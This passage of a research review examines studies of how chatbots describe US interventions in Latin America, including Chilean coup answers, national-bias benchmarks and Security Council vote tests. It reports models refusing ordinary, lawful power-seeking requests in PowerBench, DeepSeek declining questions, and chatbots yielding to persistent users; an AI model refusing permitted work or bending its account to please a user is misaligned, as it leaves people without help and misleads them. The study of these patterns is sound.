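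Two entries are wrong. Perry reprinted both without comment, although he warned readers to check ChatGPT's facts. According to the list, the Dominican intervention followed the assassination of President Joaquín Balaguer. Nobody assassinated Balaguer, who won the presidency in 1966 while foreign troops were still in the country and lived until 2002. The mistake also obscures the uprising that the troops interrupted, which aimed to restore Juan Bosch, an elected president whom the army had deposed in 1963. The entry on Grenada has US troops overthrowing Maurice Bishop in 1983, but a rival faction had shot Bishop six days before they landed.

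When asked for more detail on Honduras, ChatGPT wrote that US officials had "played a role in the decision to remove Zelaya from power". The Obama administration publicly condemned President Manuel Zelaya's removal. Its critics have mostly attacked it for later accepting an election run by the government that had replaced him. On this point, ChatGPT's answer was more critical of the US government than the evidence supports.

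ChatGPT's answer on Nicaragua was much more cautious. When Perry asked about the US role in the "coup attempt" of 2018, it replied that there was no evidence of a direct role. It added only after further questions that some opposition leaders had met US embassy officials, and that the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress finances, had provided funding in the country. It still described the effect of the money as a matter of debate.

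But the question used the Nicaraguan government's term, "coup attempt", for months of protest. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights counted more than 300 deaths in the crackdown. ChatGPT adopted the term without objecting and then denied a direct US role, so its answer combined the Nicaraguan government's language with a conclusion that suited Washington. Its later concessions are weak evidence that it had been holding anything back, because chatbots tend to give way when a user keeps pushing, whatever the user's politics.

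On Bolivia in 2019, ChatGPT gave both sides of the argument over the Organization of American States' election audit, but left out each side's best evidence, which would help readers settle the disagreement. It said that "Morales supporters and other analysts" criticised the audit for relying heavily on statistics. Researchers who reanalysed the count had a stronger criticism, that the statistics contained errors. ChatGPT also didn't mention the hidden servers and suspect signatures that the auditors had reported.

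Perry concluded that "it is difficult to sustain the argument that ChatGPT is biased" on the region's politics, and that its unprompted answers were "largely conventional". As a writer for COHA, he would be quick to notice a slant towards Washington, which gives his verdict some weight. However, as a critic of US policy, he also had reason to reject American conservatives' recent charge that ChatGPT was "woke". A conventional answer can still be Washington-centric. When he asked ChatGPT to compare Cuban and American elections and pressed it on the role of money in the United States, it said that many voters felt they had no real choice, but still called the American system "a model for other countries around the world".

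### The Chilean coup, in Spanish

*Análisis del discurso en Inteligencia Artificial* (Rojas Sepúlveda, 2025), a Chilean undergraduate thesis, gives a closer view of default accounts because it includes two plain questions and reprints a full set of answers. Rojas Sepúlveda asked GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude twelve open questions in Spanish about the 1973 coup and analysed 36 answers, one per question from each model. She used categories that linguists developed for human writing to mark words that express emotion, pass moral judgement, assign worth or show where the speaker stands.

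She concluded that none of the models was neutral. In her reading, Gemini condemned the dictatorship openly, Claude condemned it in the language of documents and institutions, and ChatGPT made excuses for it. The general conclusion is unsurprising, because she counted negative statements, and that method can't distinguish a slanted account from an accurate account of something terrible. For example, she coded as "negative" a true sentence from Claude that reported only that the armed forces, led by Pinochet, had overthrown Allende's democratically elected government.

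The answers in the annex are more useful than the coding. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were each asked to describe the Chilean coup and to say how they would explain it briefly to people who knew nothing about it. None of the six answers mentions the United States. In Claude's and Gemini's answers, the Chilean armed forces overthrow an elected president, bomb his palace and set up a dictatorship. In ChatGPT's answers, Allende's policies bring on a crisis and the military steps in, in one answer "to restore order".

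These six answers come closer to a default account than anything else in the tests on Latin America, and they don't fit the simplest version of the suspicion that models favor Washington's account. They attribute every action to Chileans, and none opens with the Cold War. But they leave out the CIA's funding of Allende's opponents and the American pressure on Chile's economy, neither of which historians dispute.

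A beginner who read any of these answers about the Chilean coup would not learn that there was a foreign role to ask about, which is a reason to call them sanitized. The need to be brief is a weak defense. Claude's explanation for beginners is a single sentence but mentions Pinochet's neoliberal economic policy, and Gemini's runs to two paragraphs and ends with the remark that Chile is still recovering. Both could have included a clause about the US role. A better defense is that Chilean officers planned and carried out the coup and that no document shows direct US participation. Historians still disagree about whether the coup would have happened without US pressure.

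When Rojas Sepúlveda asked for the main causes of the coup in Chile, two of the three answers included the United States. Gemini listed foreign intervention third of six causes and called the American role "crucial". Claude listed US pressure fourth of five. ChatGPT left out the United States and attributed the economic crisis to Allende's nationalisations and land reform, adding "the threat of a Marxist dictatorship". Its explanation of the crisis omitted Nixon's cuts to Chile's credit, although its answer to another question acknowledged American support for destabilisation.

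That question asked directly what role the United States had played. The answers in the annex compare as follows.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | "Indirect but important" in the coup | "Documented participation" in destabilising Allende's government | "Significant role" in destabilising it; no proof that Washington directly orchestrated the coup |
| Actions | CIA support for the opposition, money for destabilisation, "moral backing" for the military | Money for the opposition, propaganda, economic pressure | Secret money for parties, media, unions and business groups; limits on credit; propaganda; contacts with hostile officers; quick recognition of Pinochet's regime |
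| Motive | A Marxist government, "which represented a threat" | None given | Nixon and Kissinger "saw" Allende's Chile as a threat to US interests |
| Evidence cited | None | Declassified documents and official US investigations | None by name |

All three answers describe US efforts against Allende, but they differ mainly in how they present Washington's reasons. ChatGPT's answer first describes Nixon's officials as worried about a Marxist government in Chile. It then adds that this government "represented a threat" to security and geopolitical interests in the region, which presents the officials' fear as fact. Gemini's answer has Nixon and Kissinger, who "saw" a threat, and leaves open whether there was one. ChatGPT also calls Kissinger secretary of state, a post he took up eleven days after the coup.

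Claude's answer to the question about the coup is accurate, but it describes the destabilisation of Allende's government without addressing the hardest part, which is how that destabilisation was connected to the coup. A reader could conclude that the CIA ran the coup or that it only destabilised the government beforehand. Claude is the only one of the three models to name the kind of evidence it relies on. That evidence is entirely American, though in this case American documents exposed the operation.

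Gemini's answer is closest to the historians' accounts. It rejects the claim that the United States directly orchestrated the coup, but it describes the covert funding and economic pressure and concludes that the United States helped create the conditions that made the coup possible. Kornbluh would agree with most of this, and a former CIA officer such as Devine would object mainly to the emphasis.

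All three answers omit some well-documented matters. None mentions the failed coup of 1970 or the killing of General Schneider, although the evidence of CIA involvement in coup plotting is much stronger for 1970 than for 1973. This is forgivable because the question was about 1973, but even the critical answers therefore lack the best evidence for their criticism. None mentions Brazil, whose dictatorship also wanted Allende gone, so a reader would see only a contest between Washington and Chileans.

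### Can the ChatGPT answers be trusted?

ChatGPT's answers were notably favorable to Pinochet's coup. When asked what emotion it felt about the event, ChatGPT suggested "a sense of justice" or of restored order, whereas Claude and Gemini replied that they had no emotions. When asked how to judge the coup's legitimacy, ChatGPT answered that the coup "could be considered legitimate" as a response to an immediate threat to social order and democracy. It also said that Pinochet's regime had committed crimes against humanity and that the abuses deserved condemnation, but added that some sectors had seen certain violations as necessary for the survival of the state.

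This is odd behaviour for GPT-4o, which gave a liberal framing to American strikes and protests in the experiment by Shu and colleagues. Defending a military coup is very different from that, even if a liberal slant on American history might not extend to Chile. The account's settings may be responsible, since ChatGPT lets users save standing instructions and can draw on earlier conversations. Two of the answers open with "From one perspective" without saying whose, which would make more sense if something earlier had asked for a particular viewpoint. Rojas Sepúlveda commented that one answer "simulates a right-wing voice". Her thesis doesn't record any instructions, account settings, dates or repeat runs, so there is no way to rule this explanation out.

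Many of the quotations in the thesis also do not match its annex. In the tables of analysis, ChatGPT calls Allende a "utopian idealist" and Pinochet a "pragmatic leader", but in the annex it calls them a "socialist idealist" and an "authoritarian restorer". In the tables, ChatGPT says that Allende caused a crisis and Pinochet brought economic stability, but the corresponding answer in the annex calls Allende a defender of the democratic system and Pinochet's regime authoritarian. On the US role, the tables quote ChatGPT as describing only indirect influence to stop the spread of communism, which is much more evasive than its answer in the annex. The phrases "active role" and "covert intervention", which the tables attribute to Gemini, are not in its annex answer either, although that answer makes much the same points. Claude's answer on the US role is the same in both places.

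The differences don't all go in the same direction. ChatGPT's answer in the tables is that the legitimacy of the coup "depends on the context", which is milder than its defence of the coup in the annex. Rojas Sepúlveda may have collected some answers twice, or paraphrased them and kept the quotation marks, but the thesis doesn't explain the differences. If she did collect them twice, the same model gave noticeably different accounts of the same coup, so one answer per question was not enough.

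For these reasons, the ChatGPT answers are best treated as unconfirmed until someone repeats the test. It would not take long to open a new account, switch off its memory and ask each question ten times. Claude's and Gemini's answers are just as poorly documented, but they are easier to believe because they broadly agree with each other and with the historical record. The thesis also quotes a few phrases from the Chinese model DeepSeek to illustrate the method, and these fit the same pattern. One calls Pinochet a "repressive dictator".

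### Memorial sites in Spanish and English

GPT-4o may lean further to the right in Spanish than in English, which would make the ChatGPT answers less surprising. González Cantera and Bonacchi (2025) report something like this in *ChatGPT’s interpretation of contested memoryscapes favours the voice of current governments*. They asked GPT-4o in both languages about three places linked to dictatorships: the monument to Salvador Allende in Chile; the ESMA museum in Buenos Aires, a former navy school where the Argentine dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 tortured prisoners and sent many of them to their deaths; and the Valley of the Fallen near Madrid, which Franco had built partly with prisoners' labour and where he lay buried until 2019.

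The researchers used least-to-most prompting, which splits a large question into a series of smaller ones, each building on the earlier answers. They interpreted the answers using the Discourse-Historical Approach, a method of analyzing a text in light of its subject's history. They found that GPT-4o's answers favored "dominant, capitalist, and government-aligned perspectives" and often reinforced them with far-right rhetoric, particularly in Spanish.

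The comparison between languages is the most valuable part of the study. Models trained on Spanish text learn from the dictatorships' defenders, who write mainly in Spanish, as well as from the many Spanish accounts by victims' families, truth commissions and local historians. This may explain why the Spanish answers weren't friendlier to the victims, but there are other possible explanations. The prompting method could exaggerate a difference between languages, because a slant in an early answer carries over into the later ones. The finding covers only three sites in three countries, and it's unclear from the study's abstract whether the answers about Allende's monument followed the general pattern.

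The finding about "government-aligned" answers concerns national narratives and local politics, not alignment with the US government. The article's title refers to "current governments", which had little in common when it appeared in August 2025. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, disputed the usual estimate of how many people the dictatorship had killed. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, was a left-wing admirer of Allende, and Spain's left-wing government had passed a law in 2022 to end the Valley of the Fallen's role as a monument to Franco's side. In Chile and Spain, then, an answer could hardly follow both the government and the far right on the same point. GPT-4o may have followed each on different points, or the researchers may have used "government-aligned" more broadly, to cover the views of official institutions.

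An answer can excuse a Latin American dictatorship without giving Washington's account of it, even when Washington supported the dictatorship. The ChatGPT answers in the Chilean thesis cite chaos, a Marxist threat and restored order, which is close to how the junta justified itself. Official American accounts are now less flattering to the coup. The Church Committee criticised covert action in Chile, and the CIA has acknowledged its efforts against Allende. A test that scored answers only for sympathy with Pinochet would count ChatGPT's as pro-American, although the two plain ones don't mention the United States.

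Such answers may also be less ideological than close reading suggests. In slides on related work, Rubio described questions put to ChatGPT in several languages about politically disputed heritage, including ESMA and the Valley of the Fallen. In the preliminary results, the answers were not very coherent and tended to amplify the most popular elements. If that is right, a far-right phrase in a Spanish answer might mean only that the phrase is common in Spanish text about the site. The reader would still get a slanted answer, but the slant would vary from one answer to the next, and a study with few answers could easily mistake it for a settled position.

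### Cuba, Brazil and newer models

Most evidence on other cases comes from studies of other topics. *Echoes of Power* found that ChatGPT and DeepSeek reflected their home countries' perspectives, but they agreed on a question about Cuba. Asked whether the United States was the main cause of the crisis there, both attributed it to a "complex interplay" of factors. ChatGPT said that the United States had played a significant role but was "not the sole cause", which leaves open whether it was the main one. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, likewise rejected "a single cause". The sentences quoted from its reply don't mention the United States, so ChatGPT was more explicit about American responsibility on this question.

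*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), which is mainly about another model, reproduces a summary of the newer model GPT-5's reasoning about a request to discuss the wrongdoings of the Chinese and US governments. The summary lists US involvement in coups in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. This suggests that GPT-5 could easily recall the US part in these events, including the Brazilian coup, which was missing from the list ChatGPT gave Perry. But because the user had asked about wrongdoing, the summary doesn't show whether GPT-5 would mention the United States if asked only why Brazil's government fell in 1964.

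*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had four models score the power of the state and the strength of society in various countries over time. The researchers also tried Spanish prompts for Chile. Chile's largest single change came with the 1973 coup, when society's score collapsed and the state's rose almost to the maximum. The scores therefore represent the coup as a disaster for Chilean society, which makes ChatGPT's apologetic answers look more like an exception. But the two scales measure only what happened inside the country, so the study can't show whether the models would assign any responsibility to Washington.

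A wider comparison with Latin American opinion is less informative than it looks. *Advancing Equitable AI* (Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo, 2025) compared six models' answers to 54 questions with those of 12 people from the region. The questions came from Latin American forums on Reddit and covered subjects such as corruption and the effects of colonisation. An automatic tool rated the tone of each answer from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The people's answers, combined into two sets, had median scores of −0.85 and −0.96. ChatGPT's median was 0.998, while xAI's Grok scored −0.76. This could suggest that ChatGPT describes the region's history much more positively than its inhabitants do.

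The study's other figures make that reading doubtful. ChatGPT's answers to the 54 questions averaged 20 words, or about 1,080 words in total, and only 7.5% of those words were distinct. That implies a vocabulary of about 80 words, so ChatGPT must have repeated nearly the same sentence many times. The researchers had told it to read the questions from one file and write all the answers to another, and it seems to have filled the second file with stock phrases. Its cheerful score probably reflects that task. The human answers came from only nine men and three women, all aged 35 or under. In any case, the study did not set out to test accounts of coups or US interventions.

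None of these studies tested models in Portuguese on Brazil's 1964 coup, or in Spanish on Guatemala's 1954 coup or the contra war. Perry covered Central America, but only in English and with a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI replaced long ago. No study tested a model released in 2026 on what the United States did in a Latin American coup. Brazil would be a particularly good comparison with Chile, because in both countries local officers carried out the coup and knew that the United States wanted the president removed. If plain answers about Brazil's coup also left out the United States, the omission in the Chilean answers would seem less likely to come from one student's choice of questions.

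## Do models favour the United States when countries' versions or actions are compared?

The largest tests of how language models treat different countries mostly concern the great powers, so any conclusions about Latin America have to be extrapolated from other conflicts. These tests use two main designs. In a forced choice, researchers show a model two countries' versions of an event and ask which is correct, which can show whose national narrative the model endorses. In a country swap, they describe an act, change only the name of the country that did it, and compare the two answers, which can show whether the model applies the same standard to every country. Neither design can detect omissions like those in three chatbots' descriptions of Chile's 1973 coup, which didn't mention the United States, because the questions already name the countries.

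### Choosing between two national versions

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a forced-choice test on 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, the researchers prepared a short neutral description and two opposing statements, each presenting a different country's view. On the Greek civil war of 1946 to 1949, for example, the American statement presents US aid as a defence of "Greek democracy and stability", while the Soviet statement describes a popular movement for self-determination facing outside interference.

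The model saw the description and both statements, without labels showing whose they were. It then had to pick one of four positions: the first statement was correct, the second was correct, both were "incorrect or misleading", or both were "equally correct". The researchers asked each of four models every question three times: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B and the Russian model GigaChat-Max. On disputes between the United States and China, the answers divided as follows.

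| Model | US version | Chinese version | Both equally correct | Both incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |

The Russian model chose the American version far more often than Meta's Llama did. Llama and the Chinese model most often called both versions equally correct.

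These percentages are less precise than they look. The set contains only 14 US-China events, so three runs give 42 answers per model, and Llama's lean towards the American version is 12 answers against 10. Repeating the question adds little, because a model that accepts the American case for a sanction once will probably accept it again, so each event is in effect worth seven percentage points. A few events going the other way would erase Qwen's preference, but not GPT-4o-mini's. Many of the events also seem to have little to do with interventions. The paper's examples include early American sanctions on China, the trade war and limits on Chinese access to technology.

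The 25 events that set the United States against the Soviet Union are more relevant, since they include the wars in Korea, Cambodia and El Salvador. All four models chose the American version more often than the Soviet one. GPT-4o-mini chose the American version for 76% of events and the Soviet version for 16%. The figures were 64% and 28% for GigaChat, 52% and 12% for Qwen, and 24% and 16% for Llama, which again called both versions equally correct about half the time.

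All four models also favoured Britain over the Soviet Union, so they may prefer Western versions in general. But GPT-4o-mini chose the American version over the British one for nine of 11 events, and Qwen did so for seven. One of those events was the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States opposed the invasion of Egypt by Britain, France and Israel. Choosing the American version in that case may mean condemning a foreign intervention.

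Salnikov and colleagues then tested whether the countries' names affected the models' choices by labelling each statement with its country. With the labels, GigaChat chose the American version of US-China disputes 14% of the time, down from 71%, and mostly answered that both versions were equally correct. Qwen also called them equally correct more often. GPT-4o-mini still chose the American version 71% of the time, and Llama chose it somewhat more often than before.

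The researchers also swapped the labels, so that the American statement carried China's name and the Chinese statement carried America's. A model that favoured the name "USA" would now have chosen the Chinese text. Instead, GPT-4o-mini rejected both statements in 43% of its answers and split the rest almost evenly. Qwen rejected both in 67% and Llama in 76%, though GigaChat did so in only 14%. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the swap may have confused the models. The models may also have detected the mislabelling, since attributing Washington's reasoning to Beijing is misleading and "incorrect or misleading" was one of the options. The swap shows that the name alone did not determine the choices of most of the models, but it doesn't explain why they chose the American text so often before the swap. The overall pattern changed little when the researchers translated the prompts or asked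 for unbiased answers.

### Is the chosen version simply the better one?

A simple count of how often a model chooses the American version does not distinguish cases where that version is right from cases where it is distorted. Documents from Soviet archives show that North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval, although the Soviet Union long maintained that South Korea had started the Korean War. A model that picks the American statement on that question gives the answer historians accept. If the same model chose Dulles's claim that Guatemalans themselves had brought down Árbenz, it would be repeating a distorted account.

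In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) criticise the forced choice for having no answer key. A better version would have historians rate each pair of statements before any model saw them. The test could then count how often a model chose the American version when historians thought the other was better supported, and compare that with how often it made the opposite mistake. Guatemala would suit such a test if the statements dealt with the CIA's role, which is settled. The test would not work for statements about Washington's motives, because historians would disagree about the key.

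The wording of the statements may also influence the choice. The American statement on Greece gives dates, names the Truman Doctrine and describes what the United States did. The Soviet one refers to "certain Western powers" and gives almost no details. A model choosing the "correct" statement will find more to confirm in the American one, whatever it has learned about the Cold War. The researchers also used other language models (Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini) to draft some of the descriptions and viewpoints, which they then reviewed and edited. If those models write a stronger case for Washington than for Moscow, the results partly reflect their slant rather than that of the models being tested.

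The test's greatest weakness for Latin America is its choice of viewpoints. A model could endorse the American version of El Salvador's civil war, the Soviet version, both or neither, but there was no Salvadoran version. The researchers acknowledge that they left out perspectives from poorer countries. Most historians of the region would reject a choice between Washington and Moscow, because the war grew out of disputes over land and military rule. The test is itself Washington-centric in treating the war as a contest between superpowers. A model could reject every American statement without being able to explain why Salvadorans were fighting.

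All four models also date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody has published the same test on current ones.

### Changing only the country

Researchers can avoid the accuracy problem by inventing the events, so that no version is more accurate than another. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios, most of them set in 2028, involving war crimes, genocide, aggression and similar violations of international law. In one, Russia's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in "Eastville" to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In a second version, Ukraine drops the bomb and Russian civilians die.

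The researchers gave such pairs to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the United States, Europe and China. Each model had to classify the act in law, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the attacker or argue for the victim. This produced 5,600 pairs of answers in total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then scored how unevenly each pair treated the two countries, up to a maximum of 15. It gave 0 to 3 points on each of five dimensions: loaded wording, the apparent seriousness of the harm, the depth of the arguments, the consistency of the legal standards and the assignment of blame.

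Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than invented countries or peaceful neighbours. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. But much of the raw score is noise. Swapping the countries in a scenario changed the answer by 3.78 points on average, and rewording only the opening line of the prompt in the same scenarios changed it by 2.54, about two-thirds as much.

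The models' severity ratings hardly changed with the country. Most were at or near 10, and the two ratings in a pair differed by an average of 0.37 points for countries in conflict or tension, compared with 0.22 for the others. Wording was the dimension that worsened most for six of the seven models, so a test that collects only ratings would miss most of the difference in how the models treat countries.

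The evidence on the United States comes from only two of the 32 country pairs, and it appears to show a clear American advantage. In the comparison with China, Claude judged that 154 pairs of answers favoured the United States, 48 favoured China and 64 had no clear direction. In the comparison with Canada, 42 favoured the United States and 16 favoured Canada.

The American advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge, Claude. In a sample of US-China answers, 26 of the 33 pairs that favoured either side favoured the United States when the names were visible, compared with 15 of 28 when they were hidden. For the United States and Canada, the American share fell from 13 of 17 to 6 of 16. Claude, an American model, may have judged the answers to be more favourable to the United States than they were, or the names may have helped it detect real differences.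 Abboud and colleagues say that their design can't separate these explanations. Two human annotators nearly always agreed with Claude about which country an answer favoured, but they had seen the names too. The evidence for an American advantage is therefore weak. The evidence for the general finding that models treat adversaries unevenly is much stronger, because hiding the names barely changed the total scores.

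Even when events are invented, a model can have factual reasons for treating two countries differently. In the scenario with the 2,000-pound bomb, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-397B accepted the premise when Saudi Arabia bombed Yemenis, but when Yemen was the attacker, the model objected that Yemeni forces could not carry out such a strike. The objection is reasonable, but it counts as unequal treatment. The two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 14% and 22% of the main pairs, which accounts for much of their high scores.

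This would be a serious problem for a Latin American version of the test. If a prompt said that Guatemala's intelligence service had trained exiles to overthrow the American president, a model would be right to treat the claim as implausible. It would be fairer to swap countries that could have done the same thing, such as the United States, the Soviet Union or Brazil secretly financing the opposition in a smaller neighbour. *Poli-Bias* does not pair the United States with any Latin American country, and its scenarios are mostly about atrocities and open attacks rather than the covert funding and pressure at issue in Chile.

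### Security Council votes as an answer key

Votes in the UN Security Council provide a public record of what countries did, which the other tests lack. *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used the council's records in three tests of how models treat its five permanent members. Models generally favoured the Western members and disfavoured Russia, but the size and even the direction of the bias varied by model and task. Models that reasoned better were less biased.

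Two of those three tests had no clear standard for an unbiased answer. Choi, Choi and Jang, who all worked on the first study, tried to supply one in their follow-up, which uses 722 records, five tests and four models. Their vote simulation is the most convincing test. They told a model to vote as a country's representative on each of 66 drafts that the council had failed to adopt, then compared its votes with the country's real ones. If the model voted in favour where the country had voted against, the country's score rose by one point. The opposite mistake lowered it by one point, and mistakes involving abstentions counted for half a point. A positive total means that the model's votes were more favourable to these drafts overall than the country's real votes.

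| Model | United States | Britain | France | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0 | 20.2 | 17.2 | −30.0 | −30.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.0 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Small | 24.5 | 19.8 | 17.0 | 4.0 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 22.3 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 |

All four models overestimated how cooperative the United States had been. Part of this may be a general tendency to vote yes, since three of the models also overestimated China's support. But that tendency should have raised Russia's score just as much, because Russia also often voted against. When Choi and colleagues ranked the five countries by their voting behaviour on eight of the council's functions, the United States and Russia took the bottom two places on seven. Three of the models were roughly accurate, on balance, about Russia's opposition but missed much of America's, while GPT-4o-mini exaggerated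 Russia's. This is the best evidence discussed here that models portray the United States too favourably, because the votes are a matter of record.

In October 1986, for example, the United States vetoed a Security Council draft resolution that called for compliance with the International Court of Justice's ruling on Nicaragua. A model that had the United States vote for that draft would be making a factual mistake about an intervention. The published scores combine all 66 drafts, so they don't show how models handle votes like this one.

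Another test from the same study is weaker evidence of bias, though its results are more striking. When the researchers asked models to rank the five countries by their contribution to matters such as human rights and terrorism, three of the four models placed the United States higher than its voting record implied on all seven topics, and the fourth did so on six. They also nearly always placed China lower. But the researchers calculated the "unbiased" ranking mainly from votes on failed drafts, and it puts China first and the United States last on human rights. Few human rights lawyers would accept that as neutral. A model's ranking may reflect information about Chinese prisons as well as Chinese votes, which would not make it biased.

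GPT-4o-mini chose the American version of history more often than the other models did, but it was also the most likely to name the United States as the source of a veto. Choi and colleagues told the models, falsely, that one permanent member had vetoed a resolution that the council had in fact adopted, and asked which member was most likely to have done it. GPT-4o-mini named the United States in about 60% of cases and Russia in 37%, while the other three models mostly named Russia. The researchers treat any concentration on one country as bias, which is too strict, because the United States and Russia do cast many vetoes and are sensible guesses.

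### Helping someone take power from an American

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) presents the main evidence against a general pro-American slant. The team, based largely in Buenos Aires, tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, to see whom they help when a user asks for advice on gaining power or reducing someone else's. A user might typically want a promotion that would displace a superior or a licence that a competitor now holds. The requests mention no illegal or harmful methods.

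The models refused 3.1% of requests where the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% where someone else would lose power but the user would gain none, and 23.6% where the user would take power from someone else. The researchers then gave the user and the other party nationalities and compared the same request in both directions, such as an American seeking to displace a Brazilian and a Brazilian seeking to displace an American.

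When the user wanted to take power, the odds of a refusal were 16% lower if the target was American than if the user was. When the user only wanted to weaken someone, they were 21% lower. Models were therefore more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. But when nobody stood to lose, models favoured American users, and the odds of a refusal were 15% higher if the American was the other party. Nationality had no detectable effect on refusals of control requests, which shifted no power but which models often refuse for other reasons.

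These effects are small in practice. In the comparisons between the American and Chinese sides, for which the researchers report raw figures, reversing the nationalities changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, too little for someone using a single chatbot to notice. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Their early checks suggest that reasoning reduces refusals overall, so the pattern may differ in everyday use.

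This result measures models' willingness to help, which is different from their historical judgement, though critics who think models are hostile to the United States might cite it. A chatbot could help a Honduran firm win a contract from an American rival and still explain the 1954 coup in Guatemala in Dulles's terms. Whether a model refuses depends mainly on who might get hurt, and Martorell and colleagues found that the effect arises mostly because models protect American targets least. Models may treat those targets as strong enough to cope, in which case the pattern would reflect a view of American power rather than a dislike of American policy.

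The questions also differ in form, because *PowerBench* tells the model where the user comes from. The results are evidence against a general loyalty to the United States that shapes everything models do, but they provide little evidence about whether models tell Latin American history from the US government's perspective.

### Do models favour the countries that built them?

A model's slant may not come mainly from its developer's country. When forced to choose between countries' versions, the Russian model GigaChat often chose the American one, and *PowerBench* found that American and Chinese models leaned the same way on nationality.

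*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Grok, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek to rate world leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). It collected between 1,200 and 10,000 responses per model over three days in March 2025. All four models rated Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, but it still rated Macron above Xi and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings among countries and regions. Mistral did not particularly favour Macron.

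DeepSeek's ratings of Xi show some home-country favouritism, but all four models share a preference for Western leaders. This preference looks more like the outlook of the mainstream Western press than support for the US government of the day, since the American models rated Trump unfavourably even though he was president when the researchers ran the survey. Most of these models were probably trained on large amounts of that press coverage.

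The same researchers then instructed GPT-4o and DeepSeek to regard each leader more or less favourably and asked whether they agreed with false statements. Both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods when the instructions were more favourable. GPT-4o's agreement with damaging falsehoods changed much less. If the same pattern holds for historical events, a model biased towards Washington would be more likely to repeat a flattering official story than a model biased against it would be to repeat an invented crime. The experiment is only a hint of this, because the researchers imposed the bias and tested rumours about living politicians.

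*Echoes of Power* put each of its questions to ChatGPT and DeepSeek only once, but it includes one that the larger studies lack, on whether the United States financed Latin American dictatorships during the Cold War. Both models gave essentially the same answer, that it had supported several as part of its strategy against communism or the left, so the American model confirmed a serious charge against the United States. As the paper summarises them, however, both answers explain the support by Washington's strategic aims, as the realist school does, whereas a New Left historian would want economic interests included. Because the question contained the accusation, it can't show whether either model would have raised the subject unprompted.

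ChatGPT called Venezuela a dictatorship, while DeepSeek described it as a complex situation open to different interpretations. But DeepSeek was sometimes more lenient than ChatGPT about what the United States did abroad. On the war in Afghanistan, for example, ChatGPT wrote that the Taliban had won, while DeepSeek concluded that there was no clear victory in the traditional sense. DeepSeek refused six questions, including one on Taiwan's status and one on the Tiananmen Square massacre. These refusals concern subjects that are sensitive for China itself, and they are the clearest sign of DeepSeek's home country in the comparison.

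Celli and Samal (2025) made a smaller comparison in *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models*, asking three American and three Chinese models to fill in tables about five countries between 1600 and 2000. The Chinese models tended to attribute the power of elites to force, and the American ones to wealth and control of opinion. But each model produced its table only once, and one of the "American" models was a modified version of DeepSeek. That model and DeepSeek itself barely agreed even on the size of the countries' territories, which suggests that much of the variation was due to chance.

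### What follows for the four hypotheses

Some evidence, mainly from older models, supports the hypothesis that models side with the United States. The strongest comes from the Security Council votes, where models credited the United States with more cooperation than it gave. The preference for American versions of Cold War events is larger and more relevant to coups, but without known correct answers, nobody can say how much of it is bias. Neither result shows that a model would deny or excuse a US intervention in Latin America. A model can overestimate American cooperation and still report, as ChatGPT did when Perry asked for a list, that the CIA overthrew Árbenz.

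These results give little support to the view that models describe US foreign policy as a string of crimes. *PowerBench* is the main result that points that way, but it is about helping users. The ratings of Biden and Trump suggest a liberal lean, as does GPT-4o's liberal framing of American strikes, but this lean may not extend to foreign policy.

The third hypothesis, that models repeat mainstream scholarship, remains untested because none of these studies compared the answers with historians' conclusions. It could explain some of the apparent American bias. If historians rated the statements that Salnikov and colleagues used and sided with the American version of most events, GPT-4o-mini's 76% preference for the American version over the Soviet one would be much weaker evidence of bias.

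The evidence best fits the hypothesis that models have no single default. GPT-4o-mini chose the American version of history but also attributed vetoes to the United States, and Llama often declined to choose a version. A developer's country predicted its model's answers less well than one might expect, except for Chinese models on Chinese subjects. A model's score on any of these tests is therefore a poor guide to how it will describe the fall of Allende or Árbenz, which has to be tested directly.

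## Does the answer change with the language of the question?

For several disputed conflicts, the answer does change with the language of the question. The best evidence concerns Ukraine, the Middle East and disputes between the United States and China. Nobody has published a test that asks chatbots the same plain question in English, Spanish and Portuguese about a US intervention in Latin America.

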